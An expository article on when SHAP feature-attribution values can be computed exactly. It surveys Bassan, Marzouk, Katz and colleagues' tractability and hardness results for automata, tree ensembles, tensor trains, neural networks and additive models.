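# Shahaf Bassan's work on when Shapley value explanations can be computed

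## What is a SHAP value, and why can it be hard to compute?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a widely used method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a number or a class. SHAP gives each feature a share of that output, called its SHAP value, which can be positive or negative. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method under this name in 2017, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what the players in a cooperative game earn together. The number of steps needed to apply the formula directly doubles with each added feature. Some models have a much faster method for computing the same values, but there is probably no such method for others.

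Shahaf Bassan studies when SHAP values can be computed. Bassan began a doctorate under Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in January 2023 and was still a PhD student there in February 2026, working on explanations with provable guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan, Katz and Colin de la Higuera of Nantes, 2025) compares several versions of SHAP. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) covers a more expressive family of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) covers models that add up one function per feature. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for neural networks. Reda Marzouk, now at Montpellier, shares first authorship with Bassan on two of these four papers, and David Boetius of Konstanz does on one.

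### The formula

Take a model $f$ with $n$ features and an input $x$ whose prediction someone wants explained. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their values from $x$, while all the others count as missing. A value function $v$ turns each coalition into a number, which stands for the model's output when only that coalition's features are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

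The square bracket is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is a weight that depends only on $|S|$, the number of features in $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain the weight using random orderings. If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the SHAP value is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The weights always add up to 1. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two one-member coalitions have 1/6 each, and the two-member coalition has 1/3.

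In any order, adding the features one at a time takes $v$ from $v(\emptyset)$, where every feature is missing, to its value on the full set, which is the prediction $f(x)$. The SHAP values of all features therefore add up to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$. In most versions of SHAP, $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average prediction, so the SHAP values divide the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features.

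With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, because each feature is either in a coalition or out of it. The formula for feature $i$ pairs each coalition that lacks $i$ with the same coalition plus $i$, so even a single SHAP value depends on all $2^n$. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, thirty give more than a billion, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$. Computing the value of just one coalition can also take a long time. If features are binary and $k$ of them are missing, a plain average over their possible values includes up to $2^k$ inputs.

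### Three ways for a feature to be missing

Most trained models need a value for every feature, so the value function must specify how to replace the missing ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. In the formulas below, $D$ is the data distribution, $z$ is a random input from it, $r$ is a fixed reference input, and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]$$

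$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S})$$

Conditional SHAP uses the first formula, which averages the model's output over the data points that agree with $x$ on the known features. Interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal SHAP, takes the known features from $x$ and the missing ones from a random data point, even if the combination is unrealistic. The missing features stay correlated with one another but become independent of the known ones. Baseline SHAP takes the missing features from the reference input. Interventional SHAP is the average of baseline SHAP over random reference inputs, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi call it "random baseline".

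*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the three can differ. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores its second feature. In the data, both features are 0 with probability 1/2 and both are 1 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the reference for baseline SHAP is (0, 0).

| Version | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | SHAP values |
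|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. Under conditional SHAP, adding feature 2 first raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, because knowing that $x_2=1$ also tells us that $x_1=1$. Adding it second doesn't change $v$, because $x_1$ is already known. The average is 1/4, which is feature 2's SHAP value. Under interventional SHAP, fixing $x_2$ at 1 has no effect on $x_1$, which is still 0 half the time, so adding feature 2 doesn't change $v$ in either order and its SHAP value is 0.

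The values (1/2, 0) show which inputs the model's calculation depends on. Feature 1 raised the output from its average of 1/2 to 1, and feature 2 had no effect. The conditional values, (1/4, 1/4), reflect how well an observer could predict the output from each feature. Either feature would work equally well, so they split the credit. The baseline values, (1, 0), explain why the output is 1 here when it was 0 at the reference.

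Conditional SHAP values can mislead someone who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden attribute, because an attribute that the model ignores can still receive a large value. Sundararajan and Najmi found this with a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model gave zero weight to seven of its ten features, yet conditional SHAP assigned them non-zero values. The researchers also describe a case with sparse data, where each of an input's feature values occurs nowhere else in the dataset, so any single feature identifies the input. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and after averaging, every feature has the same SHAP value, whatever the model does.

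Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional SHAP is the right choice. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so they measure what an input does by setting it directly and leaving the others as they were. The drawback is that the model then runs on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the example, $v_{\text{int}}(\{1\})$ includes the model's output at (1, 0), a point with probability zero. This is harmless when the model is $x_1$, but a flexible model can return almost anything on inputs unlike its training data, and those outputs go into the average.

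Baseline SHAP needs no distribution, but its values depend heavily on the reference. With (1, 1) as the reference in the example, both SHAP values become 0 because the input is also (1, 1). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates the same difficulty with height and weight. An all-zeros reference is arbitrary because the meaning of zero depends on a feature's encoding, while with an average reference, height and weight receive no credit for a person who is average in both.

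Conditional and interventional SHAP give the same values when the features are independent, because the known features then carry no information about the missing ones. The additive-models paper assumes independence, so its results hold for both.

All of this concerns one input at a time, which is local SHAP. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues also study global SHAP, the average of the local values over the data distribution:

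$$\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x)\bigr]$$

This average keeps the signs, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the example, the other half of the data is the input (0, 0), for which interventional SHAP gives (−1/2, 0). Averaging this with (1/2, 0) gives feature 1 a global value of 0, even though feature 1 alone determines the output. Global conditional SHAP gives every feature of every model a value of 0 if the same distribution is used for both averages, because every coalition's value then averages to the mean prediction. Baseline SHAP with reference (0, 0) avoids the cancellation in the example and gives global values of (1/2, 0). A global value of 0 is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. The AISTATS paper does not cover other global measures.

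### When a sum with $2^n$ terms is easy

A SHAP value can have a formula with a huge number of terms and still be easy to compute, because some long sums can be rewritten as short expressions. For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 have eight subsets. Multiplying the members of each subset (the empty subset counts as 1) and adding the products gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 12 + 24 = 60. The expression (1 + 2)(1 + 3)(1 + 4) gives the same total. With a hundred numbers, the first method takes $2^{100}$ products, while the second takes 100 additions and 99 multiplications. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) used this identity in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* to collapse a sum over coalitions.

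The shortcut is even simpler for linear models. Let $f(x)=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$ and use interventional SHAP. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its actual value $x_i$ replaces its average value $\mathbb{E}[z_i]$, and $v$ changes by $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[z_i])$. Boetius and colleagues prove, in their work on neural networks, that this change is the same for every coalition. Since the Shapley weights add up to 1, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is also $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[z_i])$.

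Other sums have no such shortcut, even when they look similar to sums that do. The determinant and the permanent of an $n\times n$ table of numbers both combine $n!$ products, one for each way to pick a single entry from every row and column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Those minus signs make it possible to compute the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in $n$. The permanent can't be computed with polynomially many. This had been a conjecture since the late 1970s, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026.

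### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. If $n$ is the number of features, doubling it multiplies a running time of $n^3$ by eight, while adding a single feature doubles a running time of $2^n$. Marzouk and colleagues call a version of the SHAP problem tractable if some algorithm solves it exactly in time polynomial in the number of features and the sizes of the model and the distribution.

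Theorists argue that no such algorithm exists for a problem by comparing it with other problems for which no one has found one. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is "no". For instance, a single rejected applicant is enough to refute the claim that a model never rejects anyone.

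The class #P (read "sharp P") is about counting how many solutions a problem has. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since a correct count also settles that, and theorists widely believe that it is much harder. SHAP also involves counting. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", with $n$ binary features and all inputs equally likely. Its average output, which is $v(\emptyset)$, equals the number of accepted inputs divided by $2^n$, so anyone who can compute the average can also compute the count.

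Every hardness result of this kind depends on the assumption that the hard classes contain problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, usually stated as P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but as of the end of November 2026 nobody had published a proof. Hardness also concerns the worst case over a whole class of models. It rules out a method that is fast on every neural network, for example, but not one that is fast on many of them, a possibility that Boetius and colleagues try to exploit.

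### Four choices that define the problem

"Computing SHAP" is thus a family of problems, which the AISTATS paper sorts by four criteria. One is the version of SHAP, which can be conditional, interventional or baseline. Another is the model, which can be a linear regression, a decision tree, a set of trees, a neural network or a weighted automaton, which scores a sequence by multiplying one matrix per symbol. For sets of trees, it matters whether the trees' outputs are added up to a number (a regression ensemble) or the trees vote for a class (a classification ensemble).

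The next choice is the distribution. The features may be independent, or the distribution may be a finite dataset in which each row is a possible draw. The broadest family in the paper is hidden Markov models, which generate a sequence of values from a chain of unobserved states and include both simpler cases. Local baseline SHAP doesn't need a distribution because it uses a reference input instead. The last choice is the scope, which can be local or global. Each combination is a separate computational problem, and changing one of the four choices can turn an easy problem into a hard one.

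Earlier complexity research covered different models and distributions but mostly used conditional SHAP, the version Lundberg and Lee originally proposed. Van den Broeck and colleagues, for example, used only this definition. Popular software such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically computes interventional values instead, so the older theorems applied directly to these tools only when the features were independent.

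## For which models can SHAP be computed exactly and efficiently?

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when the features are independent, a polynomial-time method for computing the model's average output yields one for computing SHAP values, and vice versa. The theorem covers both conditional and interventional SHAP, which are the same when features are independent.

One half of the proof is short. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. The other half relies on a coalition's weight depending only on its size, which means we only need the total value of all coalitions of each size. To find these totals, we pick a number $t$ and let each feature keep its value from $x$ with probability $t/(1+t)$ and take a random value otherwise. The features are still independent, so the model's average output under these new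 probabilities is another average of the same kind. It is also a weighted average of the coalition values, where each coalition of size $k$ has a weight proportional to $t^k$. Each choice of $t$ gives one linear equation in the totals, and enough choices determine them all. With 100 features, this takes about 200 averages instead of $2^{100}$ coalition values.

For some models, the average is easy to compute. A linear regression model's average output is its output at the average input. In a decision tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the answers along the way, and the average output is the sum of the leaf values weighted by these probabilities. The average is just as easy to compute for a set of trees whose outputs are added up. Logistic regression adds one step to linear regression, passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a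 probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that its average is #P-hard to compute, even when all inputs are equally likely.

When features are not independent, conditional SHAP becomes hard to compute for almost every model. The researchers consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. Even for a model that just returns the value of that one feature, it is NP-hard to decide whether the feature's SHAP value exceeds a given threshold. They also prove that when the distribution is a finite dataset, conditional SHAP is #P-hard for every type of model that can return a single feature, including decision trees and linear regression. The hardness no longer comes from computing the average output, which takes only one pass through the dataset.

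Interventional and baseline SHAP avoid this problem. Marzouk and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for both, which works for several types of model even when the features depend on one another.

### Models as products of matrices

The algorithm treats an input as a string of symbols, one per feature, and the model as a weighted automaton. The automaton multiplies the square matrices that belong to the symbols, in order, and then uses a fixed row vector $\alpha^T$ and a fixed column vector $\beta$ to turn the product into a number:

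$$f(w)=\alpha^{T}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta$$

The number of rows in each matrix is the number of states, which measures the automaton's size. For example, an automaton with two states can count the 1s in a binary string:

$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by $A_1$ adds 1 to the top right entry of the product, while multiplying by $A_0$ changes nothing. The vectors $\alpha^T=(1,0)$ and $\beta=(0,1)^T$ pick out the top right entry, which is the count.

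Now suppose that someone wants the sum of the outputs over all $2^n$ binary strings. Matrix multiplication obeys the distributive law, so $(A_0+A_1)(A_0+A_1)$ expands to $A_0A_0+A_0A_1+A_1A_0+A_1A_1$, with one term for each string of length 2. In general,

$$\sum_{w\in\{0,1\}^n}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}=(A_0+A_1)^n$$

For $n=20$, the left side has 1,048,576 terms, while the right side takes about 20 matrix multiplications. In the counting example, the top right entry of $(A_0+A_1)^{20}$ is 10,485,760, which is the total number of 1s in all the strings, or 10 per string on average. The same shortcut works if the matrices differ from position to position. The sum is then a product of one small sum per position, like (1 + 2)(1 + 3)(1 + 4) in the earlier subset example.

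### The algorithm, step by step

To use this shortcut for SHAP, Marzouk and colleagues also write coalitions as strings, with # in place of each missing feature. If the input is 0011, the coalition of the first and third features is the pattern 0#1#. An operation called "swap" adds a feature by replacing its # with the input's value, so adding the second feature gives 001#. Another operation, "do", fills the remaining gaps from a random input. If that input is 1100, 0#1# becomes 0110 and 001# becomes 0010. The model's output on 0010 minus its output on 0110 is one sample of the change that the second feature makes.

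The interventional SHAP value of feature $i$ is the weighted average of such differences:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{p}W(p)\sum_{z}P(z)\,\bigl[f(\mathrm{do}(\mathrm{swap}(p,x_i,i),z,x))-f(\mathrm{do}(p,z,x))\bigr]$$

Here $p$ runs over the patterns in which feature $i$ is missing, $W(p)$ is the Shapley weight, and $z$ runs over all possible inputs with their probabilities $P(z)$. For 20 binary features, there are about 550 billion combinations of $p$ and $z$. But each part of the formula is itself a weighted automaton of moderate size:

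| Automaton | What it computes | States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the Shapley weight of a pattern | on the order of $n^3$ |
| Mixing (with and without swap) | 1 if a string is the correct mixture of $x$ and $z$ for the pattern, otherwise 0 | $n+1$ |
| Distribution | the probability of $z$ | size of the HMM |
| Model | the output $f$ | size of the model |

The automaton for the weights can be this small because it only has to count the # symbols and track its position in the string. The mixing automata read several strings side by side, checking one position at a time. A hidden Markov model needs no conversion because it already computes the probability of a string by multiplying matrices. Each matrix combines the chances of moving between unobserved states with the chances of producing a particular symbol.

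Two operations combine these parts. A product turns two automata into one whose output is the product of theirs. Its matrices are Kronecker products, which contain every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of the other, so its number of states is the product of the original two. A projection sums the outputs of such a product over all possible versions of one of the strings. The shortcut reduces this sum to adding a few matrices at each position.

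The algorithm then evaluates the formula from the inside out:

1. It combines the model with each mixing automaton and sums over the mixed string. This gives the model's output for any pattern and any random input, once with feature $i$ added and once without. It subtracts one from the other.
2. It combines the result with the HMM and sums over $z$, which averages the difference over the data distribution.
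3. It combines this with the weights and sums over all patterns. The number that remains is the SHAP value.

For baseline SHAP, the researchers replace the HMM with one that always generates the reference input. For global SHAP, the input $x$ becomes another string that the automata read, and one more projection averages over it. The paper's first theorem states that all four versions (local and global, interventional and baseline) can be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata. Local baseline SHAP needs no distribution, and the results for the other three versions hold under any HMM distribution.

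Polynomial time can still be slow. The running times that the paper lists for the individual steps combine to give a total that grows as the ninth power of the number of features, so doubling the features could make the calculation take 512 times as long. This is a worst-case bound that doesn't account for the many zeros in the matrices. Marzouk and colleagues note that they did not optimize the algorithm and that further work may reduce some of the exponents. They report no measured runtimes in this paper or in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*.

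### From automata to trees and linear regression

Few people use weighted automata to make predictions, but many common models can be rewritten as automata. In a decision tree, every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, so the tree's output is a sum over leaves in which each leaf's value counts only if the input passes all the tests on its path. An automaton can check these tests as it reads the string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, had already shown how to convert a tree into an automaton of proportional size. For a regression ensemble, placing the matrices of the trees' automata in blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix adds up their outputs. This doesn't work for classification ensembles, which take a majority vote instead of a sum.

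The automaton for a linear model is much like the one that counts 1s, except that each position adds its own weight. The automaton in the AISTATS paper's appendix mistakenly follows a single path and multiplies the weights instead of adding them. In the paper's example with two features, it returns −1 for the input (0, 0), where the linear model gives 0. The result still holds, since a correct automaton is easy to build. The earlier shortcut for linear models also gives their interventional SHAP values under any distribution with known averages.

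A dataset can also be rewritten as an HMM. For example, a dataset might have four rows with two binary features: 11, 11, 10 and 00. Three of the four rows start with 1, and two of these three continue with another 1. An HMM that uses these proportions generates 11 with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is the share of rows that are 11. Its unobserved state is the part of the row generated so far, so the HMM needs at most one state for each entry in the dataset.

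The second theorem follows from these conversions and states that local and global interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, regression ensembles and linear regression. This holds whether the distribution is a dataset or any other HMM, whereas TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, handles only datasets. The proofs assume that each feature has a finite number of possible values, but for trees the results also apply to continuous features, because a tree only compares each value with a finite number of thresholds.

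### Why conditional SHAP is harder

For these three types of model and for weighted automata, the choice between versions of SHAP can thus decide whether an efficient algorithm exists. The table shows the results for local SHAP:

| Distribution | Conditional | Interventional and baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | polynomial | polynomial |
| Finite dataset | #P-hard | polynomial |
| HMM | #P-hard | polynomial |

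The AISTATS paper lists conditional SHAP on datasets only as NP-hard, but Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved a stronger result. The hardness for HMMs follows from earlier results on naive Bayes distributions, which are HMMs whose hidden state never changes.

The difference arises because conditional SHAP requires a division. The conditional value of a coalition is the sum of $P(z)f(z)$ over all inputs $z$ that agree with $x$ on the known features, divided by the probability of those known values. The sum has the right form for the automata, but the divisor changes with the coalition and in general doesn't split into one factor per position. Interventional SHAP has no such divisor because it draws $z$ from the same distribution for every coalition.

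If the features are independent, the divisor is a product of separate probabilities, and the difficulty disappears. It also disappears for Markov chains, in which each value depends only on the one before it. The known features then split the chain into stretches that don't affect one another, so the division can be done separately for each stretch. Marzouk and de la Higuera found that SHAP is tractable for weighted automata under such distributions. This approach fails for an HMM because the unobserved states can connect distant features no matter which values are known.

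The simplest model in the naive Bayes theorem just returns feature 1. Its interventional SHAP values are $x_1-\mathbb{E}[z_1]$ for feature 1 and 0 for all the others, which take one subtraction to compute. But computing the conditional value of feature 1 is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for interventional SHAP doesn't help someone who needs the conditional values.

### Tensor trains and parallel computation

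In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues extend the method for interventional SHAP to a broader family of models. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. A model with $n$ binary features can be written as a table with $n$ dimensions and $2^n$ entries, one for each input. A tensor network stores such a table as many small tables that share some of their indices. Multiplying entries of the small tables and summing over the shared indices gives an entry of the big table. Physicists developed these networks to describe quantum systems, and machine-learning researchers now use them for classification and for compressing neural networks.

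When a tensor network's small tables can be connected in any pattern, computing SHAP values is #P-hard. The researchers show that a tensor network of moderate size can represent any logical formula made up of clauses that must all be true. Each clause becomes a chain of small tables, and further tables connect the chains into a grid so that they all receive the same input. One could then use the SHAP values to count the inputs that satisfy the formula, which is a classic #P-hard problem.

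A tensor train is a tensor network in which the tables form a single chain. It works like a weighted automaton for strings of a fixed length, except that its matrices can change from one position to the next. If both the model and the distribution are tensor trains, the SHAP values also form a tensor train. At each position, the algorithm merges four small tables: one from the model, one from the distribution, one for the Shapley weights, and a "router" that selects either the input's value or the random one. It then multiplies the resulting chain of matrices.

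The researchers prove that this problem belongs to a class called NC², which means that a computer with polynomially many processors can solve it in time proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so the processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time. Each round halves the number of matrices, so a chain of 1,024 takes 10 rounds, compared with 1,023 steps when working from left to right. Each multiplication also takes only logarithmic time, because the processors can compute all the products of entries at once and then add them in pairs. Multiplying the logarithmic number of rounds by the logarithmic time for each round gives the square.

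Parallel computation reduces running time but not total work. It can even increase the work, because merging neighbours requires multiplying whole matrices, while a single processor can carry one vector along the chain. Still, membership in NC² is a stronger result than polynomial time, since theorists widely believe that some polynomial-time problems can't be sped up this way.

The result extends to decision trees, tree ensembles with summed outputs, linear models and linear recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. For trees, the researchers assume that all the paths from root to leaf are already listed, which takes polynomial time and has to be done only once per tree. The distribution can be any tensor train. This includes every HMM, as well as Born machines, which use a rule from quantum physics to calculate probabilities.

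### Binarized neural networks

Tensor trains also make exact SHAP values possible for some neural networks. In a binarized neural network, all weights and all signals between neurons are either −1 or +1. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs match the sign of their weights and switches on if the count reaches a threshold $R$. A single binarized neuron is much easier to handle than a logistic regression model because, with $n$ inputs, the count has only $n+1$ possible values, while a sum with arbitrary weights can have $2^n$.

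Even so, Marzouk and colleagues prove that SHAP is #P-hard for binarized networks with just one hidden layer, so making networks shallower does not avoid the difficulty. They start from a logical formula in which every clause contains three conditions, at least one of which must be true. Each clause gets a hidden neuron that switches on if any of its three conditions holds, and the output neuron switches on only if all the hidden neurons do. The network therefore accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, and one could again use the SHAP values to count them.

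Making the networks narrower does help. The researchers convert a network into a tensor train by giving each neuron in the first hidden layer its own counter. A counter can stop at $R$, because the neuron is already on by then. The counters run side by side, so with $W$ neurons there are about $R^W$ combinations to track. The later layers receive only the first layer's on-off pattern, so one can run each of the $2^W$ possible patterns through the rest of the network and store the results in a table. The conversion takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. In this version of the construction, $W$ is the width of the first hidden layer alone.

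With $R=4$, a width of 3 gives a factor of 64, but a width of 30 gives about $10^{18}$. Thirty neurons is a small layer for most neural networks, so the method is practical only for very narrow ones. The threshold $R$ can be as large as the number of inputs $n$, which makes the factor $n^W$. This is polynomial for any fixed width, but the exponent rises with each added neuron. If $R$ is also fixed, the width affects only the constant in front and not the exponent of $n$. Developers have some control over the threshold. Marzouk and colleagues point to work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who kept thresholds low during training to make binarized networks easier to verify.

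## Where is exact computation intractable, and why?

The polynomial-time algorithm for sets of trees does not work when the trees vote for a class instead of having their outputs added up. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values for voting trees is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula with up to three conditions per clause can be satisfied.

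### From a formula to a set of trees

A formula with two clauses is enough to show how the proof works:

$$(x_1\text{ or }x_2)\text{ and }(\text{not }x_1\text{ or }x_2)$$

This formula is true exactly when $x_2=1$. To turn it into a classification ensemble, we add a feature, $x_3$, and build one tree per clause. Tree A votes 1 if the first clause is true and $x_3=1$, and Tree B does the same for the second clause. A third tree always votes 0. The ensemble needs two of the three votes to output 1, so it does so only if A and B both vote 1, which means the formula is true and $x_3=1$.

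We compute the baseline SHAP value of $x_3$ for the input (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0). Features in the coalition are 1 and missing features are 0, so the four coalitions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ correspond to their four possible assignments. The table shows how much the output changes when $x_3$ joins each coalition.

| Coalition | Weight | $(x_1,x_2)$ | Tree A | Tree B | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
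| empty | 1/3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1} | 1/6 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1/6 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1/3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of $x_3$** | | | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The majority vote changes exactly when the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ make the formula true, so the SHAP value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If no values made the formula true, every change would be 0, so the SHAP value would be 0 too. Computing the SHAP value therefore shows whether the formula can be satisfied.

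The same construction works for any number of clauses. A formula with $m$ clauses needs $m$ clause trees and $m-1$ trees that always vote 0, so a majority for 1 requires every clause tree to vote 1. Each tree has at most four tests. A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible assignments, and with a fast method for SHAP we could tell whether any of them satisfies the formula without trying them all.

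### Why adding is easier than voting

If the ensemble adds up the trees' outputs instead, the SHAP value of $x_3$ is 2/3 + 5/6 = 3/2. We can compute the SHAP value for each tree separately and add the results, because any change in the ensemble's output is the total of the changes in the trees' outputs. The SHAP value is easy to compute for each tree, so it is also easy to compute for the whole ensemble.

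A majority vote also depends on which trees vote 1 at the same time, and the SHAP values of the individual trees don't contain this information. Suppose the model has two features, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). In the first ensemble, two identical trees vote 1 only when both features are 1, and a third tree always votes 0. In the second, one tree votes 1 only when both features are 1, another votes 1 only when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and the third always votes 0. In both ensembles, the SHAP values of $x_2$ for the three trees are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the majority vote gives $x_2$ a value of 1/2 in the first ensemble and 0 in the second, because no two trees in the second ever vote 1 together.

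The difficulty thus comes from the threshold that turns a total into a class. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show that the problem stays hard if the trees output probabilities and the ensemble compares their average with a threshold. The average probability itself is easy to explain because it is a rescaled sum. The summed score of boosted trees is also easy to explain, but converting it to a probability with an S-shaped curve makes the problem hard again. With binary features, such a model can represent any logistic regression, whose average output is #P-hard to compute.

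### Additive models

There is a similar gap between regression and classification for generalized additive models, which add up one function per feature:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1f_1(x_1)+\dots+\beta_nf_n(x_n)$$

Many practitioners consider these models easy to interpret because each feature has its own term. In their work on additive models, Bassan and colleagues examine whether their explanations are also easy to compute, assuming independent features. For regression, the linear shortcut carries over, and the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

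$$\phi_i=\beta_i\bigl(f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(z_i)]\bigr)$$

The only step that takes much computation is averaging a function of one feature. If the feature has few possible values, we can weight the function's value at each one by its probability and add up the results. If $f_i$ is a spline, which is a curve pieced together from polynomials, we can calculate the average with a formula. The researchers' algorithms for these cases take time proportional to the size of the model.

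Averaging can be hard if $f_i$ is a neural network and the feature has a huge number of possible values, such as the about $10^{19}$ values of a 64-bit number. The researchers prove that computing the SHAP values is then #P-complete. If the distribution is a finite dataset, however, one pass through its rows gives the average.

The paper states the same result for functions made of boosted trees, but it can't hold for ordinary trees whose outputs are summed. If such trees compare a single feature with 1,000 thresholds in total, their sum is constant on each of at most 1,001 intervals, so its average is easy to compute. The paper also lists regression with general tree ensembles as #P-complete, which conflicts with the tree-by-tree calculation and with the algorithm by Marzouk and colleagues.

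For classification, the model outputs 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the score is $x_1+x_2$ and the threshold is 2. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the score, but it changes the class only if $x_2$ is 1. A feature's effect on the class therefore depends on the coalition, so the shortcut no longer works. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values for classification is #P-complete for all the additive models they study, even if each feature has only a few possible values.

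Exact computation can be tractable when coefficients have low precision. For example, a model with 100 yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, has $2^{100}$ inputs but only 1,001 possible totals. An algorithm can process the features one by one, tracking the probability of each total, in about 100,000 updates. To get SHAP values, it must also track the coalition's size. If the points could be any whole number with up to 30 binary digits, there could be more than 100 billion totals, and this method would be far too slow.

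The researchers prove that this approach takes polynomial time if each feature has few possible values, the coefficients are short and the model's output stays within a polynomial bound. To use it on existing models, they suggest rounding the coefficients. The resulting SHAP values are exact for the rounded model, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

### Smaller trees or fewer trees

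Developers could also try to make voting trees easier to explain by using smaller trees or fewer of them. But Bassan and colleagues' work on ensembles shows that, with independent features, SHAP values remain #P-hard to compute even if no tree exceeds some constant size.

Their proof starts from a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is true when at least one of its $n$ alternatives holds. An alternative holds when all of its conditions are true. They build $n$ trees that each check one alternative and add $n-1$ trees that always vote 1. One more vote then makes a majority, so the ensemble accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. The SHAP values can therefore be used to count those inputs, which is #P-hard.

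It is easy to find one input that satisfies a DNF formula, but hard to count all such inputs, because the formula's terms can overlap. With two binary features, $x_1=1$ holds for half of all inputs and so does $x_2=1$, but together they cover only three quarters. In a decision tree, each input reaches exactly one leaf, so we can add up the counts for each leaf.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, generalize this observation to logical circuits. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits in which the alternatives joined by an "or" never hold at the same time and the parts joined by an "and" share no features. Decision trees can be written as such circuits. The result assumes independent features, and the problem becomes #P-hard if either property is missing.

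Using fewer trees does help. Choosing one leaf from each tree fixes all the votes, and $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each have at most $m^k$ such combinations. We could therefore merge the trees into one decision tree with at most $m^k$ leaves by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then doing the same with the third, and so on. Three trees with 16 leaves each give at most 4,096 combinations, but thirty give up to about $10^{36}$.

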